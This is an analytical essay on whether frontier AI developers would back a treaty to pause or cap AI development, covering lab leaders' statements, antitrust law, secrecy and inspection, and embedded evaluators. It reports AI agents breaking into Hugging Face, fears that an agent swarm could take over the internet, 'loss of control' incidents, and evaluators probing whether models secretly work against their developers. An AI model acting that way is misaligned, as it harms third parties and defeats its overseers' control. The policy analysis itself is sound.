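Some evidence suggests that at least one developer sees itself in the milder game. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this offer, along with Anthropic's view that pausing alone would only change who was in front. The offer required no sacrifice from Anthropic, since nobody had met its condition. The precedent is also poor, since no lab paused when the Future of Life Institute asked all of them, in a 2023 open letter, to stop large training runs for six months (Felstead, 2026).

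OpenAI slowed down on its own in August 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release, and said OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and the company used the time to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring. A developer will evidently stop for a few weeks to fix its own problems, but stopping for years because of a danger it shares with everyone else is much harder.

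### What Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg want

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave the fullest account of a developer's reasons for restraint. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do if it were more capable. He worried that in six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

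His plan has three steps. The first is to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

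In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he wants to keep the American lead over China. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports his fear that China could come to dominate the world if the United States held back and China then broke its word. By his own account, he favours a slower race with enforced rules, and he has not endorsed anything like MIRI's compute cap.

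Altman came to the idea more gradually. In 2023 he criticised the letter calling for a six-month pause for missing most of the technical detail, according to Inc. Russia. At the G7 summit in June 2026 he said countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, and that AI safety should not be left to technology companies, according to SecurityWeek. In July he told reporters that pacing AI as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest".

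His stated difficulty is with the mechanism. Inc. Russia reported that he wanted one that would neither let the largest developers use regulation to close the market nor look like collusion between them. OpenAI then still opposed direct government regulation of AI models and preferred that independent industry bodies check them. After Amodei's essay, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but that the "details need working through".

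Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has emphasized what each company does internally. When the White House published its accord with developers at the end of September, he called it "a significant positive step" that the major American labs had committed to internal controls and several layers of audit. He thought this should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. A company can meet that standard without slowing its development work.

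All three could honestly say they support safety rules. A treaty that set common tests might suit any of them, but one that capped training compute as low as MIRI's draft does would go well beyond what any of them has asked for.

### Investors and the belief in one's own lab

Slowing down could cost a developer's investors a lot of money. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on optimism about AI. The Business Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public. A company preparing to go public has an obvious reason not to announce that its product will stop improving.

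Directors also have fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty they owe to the company and its shareholders. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering a joint slowdown, lists these duties among the risks. This risk is easy to exaggerate. Developers face commercial pressure to race, but the law mostly doesn't force them to. American courts seldom overrule a board's honest and informed decision, and Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Shareholders would also find it hard to sue directors for obeying a statute.

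A more stubborn obstacle is that each lab may think itself the most careful, as Felstead notes, and conclude that it should keep going, though they cannot all be right. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), tried to deal with this by promising to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would judge whether a project qualified, so the promise depends on the company admitting that a rival is both ahead and trustworthy.

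The same reasoning applies between countries. Anthropic has argued that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. Amodei wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. A developer that believes this will be reluctant to stop first, but it could still support a treaty that stops everyone. A company that sincerely fears a careless winner should prefer no winner to a careless one, though it may like winning the race itself best of all.

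China's reaction does little to reassure such companies. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. B3 looks well founded for American developers with respect to their Chinese rivals.

### Antitrust

Competition law gives developers a further reason to be wary of agreeing on limits with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. Other agreements are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without considering the justification, and these usually include deals between competitors to limit output.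 If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to stop developing new models for a year, a court could well see that as a deal to limit output.

Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

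The risk depends on how developers arrange a pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions, all of which begin with tests for dangerous capabilities. The right-hand column gives Felstead's view of the law.

| Version | How a pause happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has made an agreement |
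| Collective agreement | Developers promise each other to pause under set conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every developer's models, and all pause if any model fails | Lower than for a collective agreement, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A statute orders developers to test and pause | Largely gone, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Developers in a private agreement would need firm promises, notifications, inspections and penalties to trust each other, but a prosecutor would use the same things to prove that they had made a deal.

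Amodei wrote that the US government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

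Several current and former antitrust officials agreed with him about safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offering a meeting to any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Their model is a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks.

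That statement covers warnings about attacks and ways to defend against them. It does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop a product or when to release it, which a slowdown would involve. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection.

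Antitrust law gives a developer a good reason to refuse a private pact, but campaigners can also use it to argue for a treaty, because a treaty binds companies through statutes. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for a statute, even one that would harm other competitors, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. Google and Meta could jointly ask for a treaty with little antitrust risk, provided that they did not also agree privately to slow down while they waited.

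### Rules that shut out rivals

The freedom to lobby is part of what worries critics. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted barriers that would keep out challengers. Some of the harshest criticism came from opposite political camps. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would strangle new companies, while Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse". Lawmakers and smaller technology companies raised similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

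The suspicion is reasonable, because the costs of audits and safety teams do not shrink much with company size and so weigh more on a start-up than on Google. AI Central points out that a developer that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may go on sale. The leading labs also have a commercial motive. Inc. Russia reported that after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model anyone can download and run, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight said such models could undermine the leading labs' business.

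A strict treaty might protect the incumbents even better than a lax one. Under MIRI's draft, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling the models they had, and no newcomer could legally train a rival. The two companies would still compete with each other and with models that people had already downloaded. They would also lose the growth that investors have paid for, which is probably why no large developer has asked for such strict limits.

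Smaller companies may accept common standards. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in September that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write the rules for such an important technology. Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris Call. A treaty negotiated by governments would at least partly answer his complaint about who would write the rules.

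Self-interest also does not show that a warning is false. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) summarised a common objection to the July petition, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The industry's answer is in the payoff table, where a company that holds back alone gets nothing. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether that answer is sincere. A good test would be whether a developer still supported a rule after learning that it would burden the developer more than its rivals.

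### What companies have signed

The 1,386 people who signed the July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for tools to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the initiative as companies, according to Inc. Russia, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

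Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed the Paris Call in November: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

| Company | "Pacing the Frontier", endorsed as a company | White House Accord | Paris Call, 9 November list |
|---|---|---|---|
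| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Unknown (senior staff signed) | Yes | No |
| Meta | Unknown (senior staff signed) | Yes | No |
| xAI | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) | Unknown (chief executive signed) | No | No |

A "no" means only that the company was not among the signatories. It may have refused, or nobody may have asked it.

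In Washington, Google and Meta accepted four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and attempts to hack other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories will also meet to set safety standards, and they agree that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

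The Paris Call also provides for independent evaluation, and Google and Meta had already accepted something similar in Washington. Apart from the promises on shutdown mechanisms and national standards, the commitments they had not signed were mostly about sharing the results with others. Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board.

Neither company's reason for staying off the Paris list is known. They may have disliked the disclosure, or preferred to deal with their own government, which did not sign in Paris either. BetaKit questioned how effective the commitments could be without broader support.

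The accord fits B1 well because it asks companies to give up very little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In return, companies improve their reputation somewhat with a nervous public and help write the standards. A developer that stays out lets its competitors design tests it may later have to pass. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the commitments legal force, which makes influence over the standards more valuable.

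The record provides mixed evidence on argument B. Anthropic and OpenAI signed everything in the table, so at least some developers will join agreements that mention limits. But none of these texts would have stopped a training run, and no government has yet offered developers a treaty to support or oppose. The record therefore doesn't show how they would respond to a treaty that required them to give up a lot.

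### Safe Superintelligence

SSI is the hardest of these companies to fit into a treaty, because it exists to build superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, launched it with two co-founders in June 2024, and it has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In its founding statement, the company promised to develop a single product, a safe superintelligence, without short-term commercial pressure. Threatening to exclude SSI from markets would put little pressure on it until it had something to sell.

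Within about a week of the launch, Guerreschi appealed to Sutskever to support international control instead. He suggested that Sutskever follow Oppenheimer's example and work with other leading scientists on an equivalent of the report behind the Baruch Plan. He also quoted Sutskever's earlier remark that it would be important for several countries to build human-level AI together. Guerreschi guessed that Sutskever had since lost faith in global coordination and decided that the best he could do was to make the technology safe himself. Sutskever is not known to have replied publicly.

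Two years later, Sutskever signed "Pacing the Frontier". The site lists him as chief executive of SSI, and he is the only person from the company among the first 20 signatories it displays. He commented that future AI would be extraordinarily powerful and would require unprecedented measures "such as the ones described here". He added that these measures would work only if countries acted together, and warned that doing it badly could make matters worse.

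This is more support for international control than would be expected from SSI's absence from the other two lists. But he did not say what a good implementation would look like, so he could still reject almost any particular treaty. A slower, supervised route to superintelligence might suit SSI, but a halt lasting decades would leave it doing safety research without a product.

Sutskever's signature does not commit SSI to anything. The site says that comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. A chief executive can usually commit a company by signing in its name, but Sutskever signed as an individual, so his successor could ignore the petition. SSI has already changed chief executives once, when Daniel Gross left in 2025 and Sutskever took over.

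Other developers also have to consider SSI when they estimate whether everyone will hold back. They know what its founder signed, but they know very little about what the company is building or how close it is to finishing.

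## What secrecy protects and what a treaty must see

According to premise B1, a developer that joins a treaty gives up some of its secrecy. The more inspectors need to see of what the developer hides, the more secrecy it gives up. They need to see only a little of it under a treaty that limits computing power, but a great deal under one that restricts research.

### What developers hide, and why

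Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are good reasons, but a company can also give them when its real motive is less respectable.

| What developers hide | Legitimate reason | Self-serving reason |
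|---|---|---|
| Weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | A thief could run the model without its safeguards | Outsiders cannot study the model's flaws |
| Training methods | Rivals could copy expensive research | Nobody learns whose data the company used, or which safety work it skipped |
| Compute plans | Suppliers could raise prices, and rivals would learn the schedule | The company can race while calling for restraint |
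| Capabilities | Details of a dangerous skill could help criminals | Regulators react later |
| Incidents | Attackers could exploit a flaw before the company repairs it | The company avoids lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Funding | Investors often want privacy | Nobody learns who is pressing for quick results |

Theft is a real danger. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug in October 2026. Outside inspectors can be vulnerable too. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

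Some reasons for secrecy are self-serving. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep its next incident quiet.

### What inspectors would need to see

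What inspectors have to check depends on what the treaty forbids. If it caps training compute, as MIRI's draft does, they mainly have to find the chips and work out what the chips are being used for. If it sets capability thresholds, as OpenAI proposed, they have to test the models.

| What inspectors check | Evidence they need | Secrets this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips are | Sales records, electricity use, site visits | Some compute plans |
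| How large a training run is | Number of chips and hours of use | Some compute plans |
| What happens inside a permitted run | Code and supervised access to data | Training methods |
| Whether anyone is doing forbidden research | Interviews, documents, whistleblowers | Training methods and research plans |
| What a model can do | Permission to run it, even before release | Capabilities |
| What has gone wrong | Logs and incident reports | Incidents |

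Funding does not appear in the second table. Inspectors can test a model without copying its weights, and a treaty would need developers to guard those weights closely, because a stolen copy could end up with someone who ignores the treaty.

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they run, without knowing how the model works. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. A thousand of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 16 chips would need about five years, which helps explain why the draft allows unmonitored clusters up to that size. Many hidden clusters working together could reach the limit sooner.

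Big data centres are hard to hide. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 draws as much as a town. He also estimates, though he calls this speculative, that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could count new processors as they leave.

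Inspectors would still have to tell whether chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher describes two methods that might work.

- Inspectors could limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group processes different data, and the groups must constantly exchange updates to the model. Groups that only answer users' questions have little to send each other, so a slow connection would obstruct training but not ordinary use.
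- The owner could record the work its chips did, and inspectors could repeat a small, randomly chosen part of it. If the results match, the record is probably honest. The sample would expose some of the company's code, so inspectors would need to rerun it on a secure machine that they could not copy from.

A third option is for the chips to report their own use, but Scher thinks current chips are not secure enough to stop a government that owns them from tampering with them. All of this research is at an early stage, and better methods of training across distant sites could make the speed limits ineffective.

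Small sites are harder to find, and forbidden research is harder still, because a few people can do it with modest equipment. Scher calls this one of the plan's weak points. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information among their agreement's risks. Developers' fear for their secrets is therefore reasonable, but it is a stronger objection to the research rules than to the compute cap.

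### Why silence is hard to read

SSI publishes almost nothing about its work, and a suspicious outsider might conclude that it has something to hide. Economists have a well-known argument for that conclusion. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately modelled sellers who know the quality of what they sell and can prove it at no cost.

Suppose three developers' safety practices score 90, 60 and 30, and each developer is rewarded according to the score outsiders believe it has. If all three stay silent, outsiders assume that each scores the average, 60. The best developer gains by proving its 90. Outsiders then assume an average of 45 for the two silent developers, so the middle one publishes proof of its 60. Outsiders can then infer that the last silent developer scores 30.

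This argument fails when disclosure harms the developer. If a developer loses 20 by proving its claim, perhaps because the proof reveals trade secrets, the best developer still publishes and keeps 70. The middle one would keep 40 by publishing but gets 45 by staying silent, so it stays silent alongside the worst, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. The argument also fails when nobody can check a claim, because the worst developer can then announce a 90 as easily as the best.

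The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies mostly on public evidence. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company that discloses nothing may also not know how safe its models are, because it has not tested them.

Another complication in AI is that the same news, such as a sudden jump in capability, can delight investors and alarm regulators. SSI has nothing to sell yet, so it also has no customers to reassure. Its silence is about equally consistent with a breakthrough, a lack of progress or a fear of spies.

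Some disclosures, such as OpenAI's perplexity figures, show a developer's progress without revealing how the developer achieved it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI suggested the measure could help with pacing the frontier. Outsiders still have to trust the figures. Inspectors who could confirm them would help honest developers and would make a refusal to publish more suspicious than it is now.

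### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that under a treaty, complying is worth 3 to a developer and secretly training a forbidden model is worth 4. If inspectors catch the developer, a penalty of 5 reduces that 4 to −1. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating is worth 4 − 5d on average, which is less than 3 once d is above 20%.

Secrecy lowers d, the chance of detection. Suppose inspectors have three independent ways to discover an illegal training run: electricity records and employee reports, each with a 10% chance of exposing it, and checks on chip use, with a 15% chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85), or about 31%, which makes cheating worth 2.4. If the company frightens its staff into silence and keeps inspectors away from its chips, only the electricity records remain, so the chance of detection falls to 10% and the value of cheating rises to 3.5.

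Electricity records and well-designed chip checks would reveal little about how a company trains its models. Employees could reveal more, but a treaty could limit them to reporting violations, and only to inspectors who must keep the details confidential.

Secrecy also makes it harder to clear an innocent company. If inspectors wrongly punish a compliant developer with probability f, holding back is worth 3 − 5f, which gives an honest developer a reason to want good inspections. The probability of detection, d, then has to exceed f by 20 percentage points, so a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the required d to 30%.

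With larger stakes, detection may not be enough to deter cheating. A company that valued a secret superintelligence at 10 would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still have 5 after the penalty. A penalty of 14 would deter it only if d were above 50%. Inspectors would also have to find the project before it succeeded. A company that controlled a superintelligence might not care about penalties, and if nobody controlled it, penalties would come too late.

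### Two treaties and two industries

Chemical companies once had similar worries about inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows international inspectors into commercial plants because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. The convention's confidentiality annex governs what inspectors may do with the information they collect.

The convention also allows a state to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. "Managed access" lets the hosts remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. Inspectors could find out whether a plant had made nerve agent without learning its recipe for a pesticide.

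Chemical companies helped work out these rules by advising negotiators in the 1980s and hosting trial inspections. The main American trade association urged the Senate to approve the convention. Its members also had money at stake, since the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, site visits and investigations. American drug companies feared that visitors would learn about their microbial strains and production processes. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would not catch cheats, and the talks collapsed.

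Detection probably mattered more than confidentiality rules, which cannot explain the difference by themselves because the biological protocol had managed access too. A militarily useful chemical arsenal usually takes tonnes of material, and inspectors know which chemicals to look for. A biological weapon can start from a single vial, and its makers can grow the agent in ordinary equipment and clean up quickly. Inspections would have exposed drug companies' secrets, and many experts doubted that inspectors would find anything.

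Chemical manufacturers also had a decade to test inspections and shape the text, and successive American administrations supported the result. In 2001, by contrast, the leading American drug companies and the White House both opposed the protocol. Two cases are too few to say which factor was decisive.

The chemical weapons treaty is also less successful than it looks. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. No state requested a short-notice inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the most demanding form of managed access remained untried. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

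AI data centres resemble chemical plants. They are large and depend on a few suppliers, and inspectors could check something narrow, such as whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations. Algorithmic research is more like biology. Companies would therefore probably accept a compute cap more readily than a research ban. MIRI's draft contains both. Campaigners could also copy the chemical treaty's trade restrictions, and should involve developers in trial inspections long before there is a text to ratify.

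### Evaluators inside the companies

Something like trial inspections has begun at Anthropic and OpenAI, after Amodei and Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover.

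Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Its other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

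Even limited access for an outside reviewer can help the public judge a redaction. For an earlier review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark every place where such non-public evidence affected its conclusions.

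OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. As ITPro describes the plan, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

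OpenAI's terms for Transluce are tighter than Anthropic's for METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. It says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

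Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

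Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that the programme is voluntary. He argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but thinks it plausibly meets the weaker promise in the White House Accord. That seems fair for a first phase. The follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027 will show whether access widens.

Limits on access matter more for a treaty than limits on publication. An inspectorate could keep a company's secrets and publish only whether the company had complied. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and under a treaty, similar reports could go to an international body instead. But inspectors could not do their job if the company decided each time what they could see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject individual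 inspectors, but only before it receives notice of an inspection.

### Incidents, insiders and chips

Embedded evaluators see only the companies that let them in, so inspectors would also need evidence from other sources. The Paris Call includes promises on incident reporting and confidential channels for whistleblowers, but governments still have to set up those channels, and companies that did not sign have made no such promises.

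Protection for insiders is uneven. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October without a good explanation. The firings may have been unrelated to speaking out, but unexplained firings can still make other employees more cautious.

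Chip monitoring is mostly still a proposal. In his second essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei endorsed three American bills on chips, including one on chip security (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wants a law to require embedded evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for work that helps labs inspect each other (Mowshowitz, *AI #189*). Mutual inspection could suit companies that distrust governments, though most would be especially reluctant to let a rival see their training code.

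### How developers compare

For the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on six subjects. Two of these are information sharing and governance, which includes whistleblowing. The experts used evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June, before most of that year's incidents and pledges.

| Developer | Overall | Information sharing | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
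|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | D− | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | No |

The information-sharing grade partly measures agreement with campaigners, because it includes whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A good grade for openness also does not mean a company will limit its AI development. Anthropic came first, but the institute lists it among four developers that weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

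*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower, academic ranking of what developers disclose about their flagship models. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of that fall may be due to the researchers making several of the 100 indicators harder to satisfy, a change described in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

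IBM scored 95 on an AI transparency index, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14, according to AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. If so, developers could disclose more than they do without ruining their businesses. But IBM is not racing to build the most capable model, so it may have less to lose by being open.

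SSI is in neither index. The Future of Life Institute concentrates on companies that have deployed the most capable models, and all 13 companies in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) had a model to assess. A developer can therefore avoid a bad grade by releasing nothing, even though unreleased models would matter most for a superintelligence treaty.

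Inspectors could still learn something about SSI without its help. In April 2025 Google's cloud division announced that it would supply the company with AI chips. If a treaty required cloud providers to report their largest customers' use of computing power, inspectors could use Google's records to roughly estimate how large a model SSI could be training, though not to learn its training methods.

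## How developers could be bound

A treaty binds developers through their governments, so a developer can block a treaty only by persuading governments not to join. Governments can also put pressure on a foreign developer by closing their markets to it or cutting off its supply of chips. How well each method works depends on the company. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a hard case because it is small, works in two countries and has had nothing to sell.

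### Where SSI is exposed

Outsiders know more about SSI's money and suppliers than about its research. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and hired more than 50 people for its offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. About $5 billion of the money came from Nvidia, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also invested.

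Until July, SSI relied mainly on Google's AI chips (The Decoder, *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*). It then agreed to use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. SSI says Nvidia's money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

SSI originally said it would release nothing before superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. But in August one of its investors said its first language model was days away, Globes reported. If SSI still has nothing on sale, a launch would bring it under several more rules.

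### Law in the home state

The most direct way to bind a developer is for the state where it works to join the treaty and pass a law. The law can require a licence for large training runs, let inspectors into offices and data centres, and make unlicensed training a crime. Under licensing, the developer has to justify a training run before starting it, so regulators don't have to catch it afterwards. Criminal penalties are especially useful against a company like SSI, which has so little revenue that a fine set as a share of it would cost almost nothing. A court could still imprison an executive.

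Whether such a law would cover SSI depends on its thresholds. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if their developers also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. SSI has no sales, but it may well spend enough to qualify. The rules would not cover it if it found a method that needed less computation than the threshold, and Sutskever has told associates that he has a "different mountain to climb".

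The law must also specify when its duties begin. Duties that begin when a company releases a model would apply to OpenAI several times a year but never to SSI, while duties that begin with training or internal use would apply to both. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SSI has an office in California, but that state's law imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

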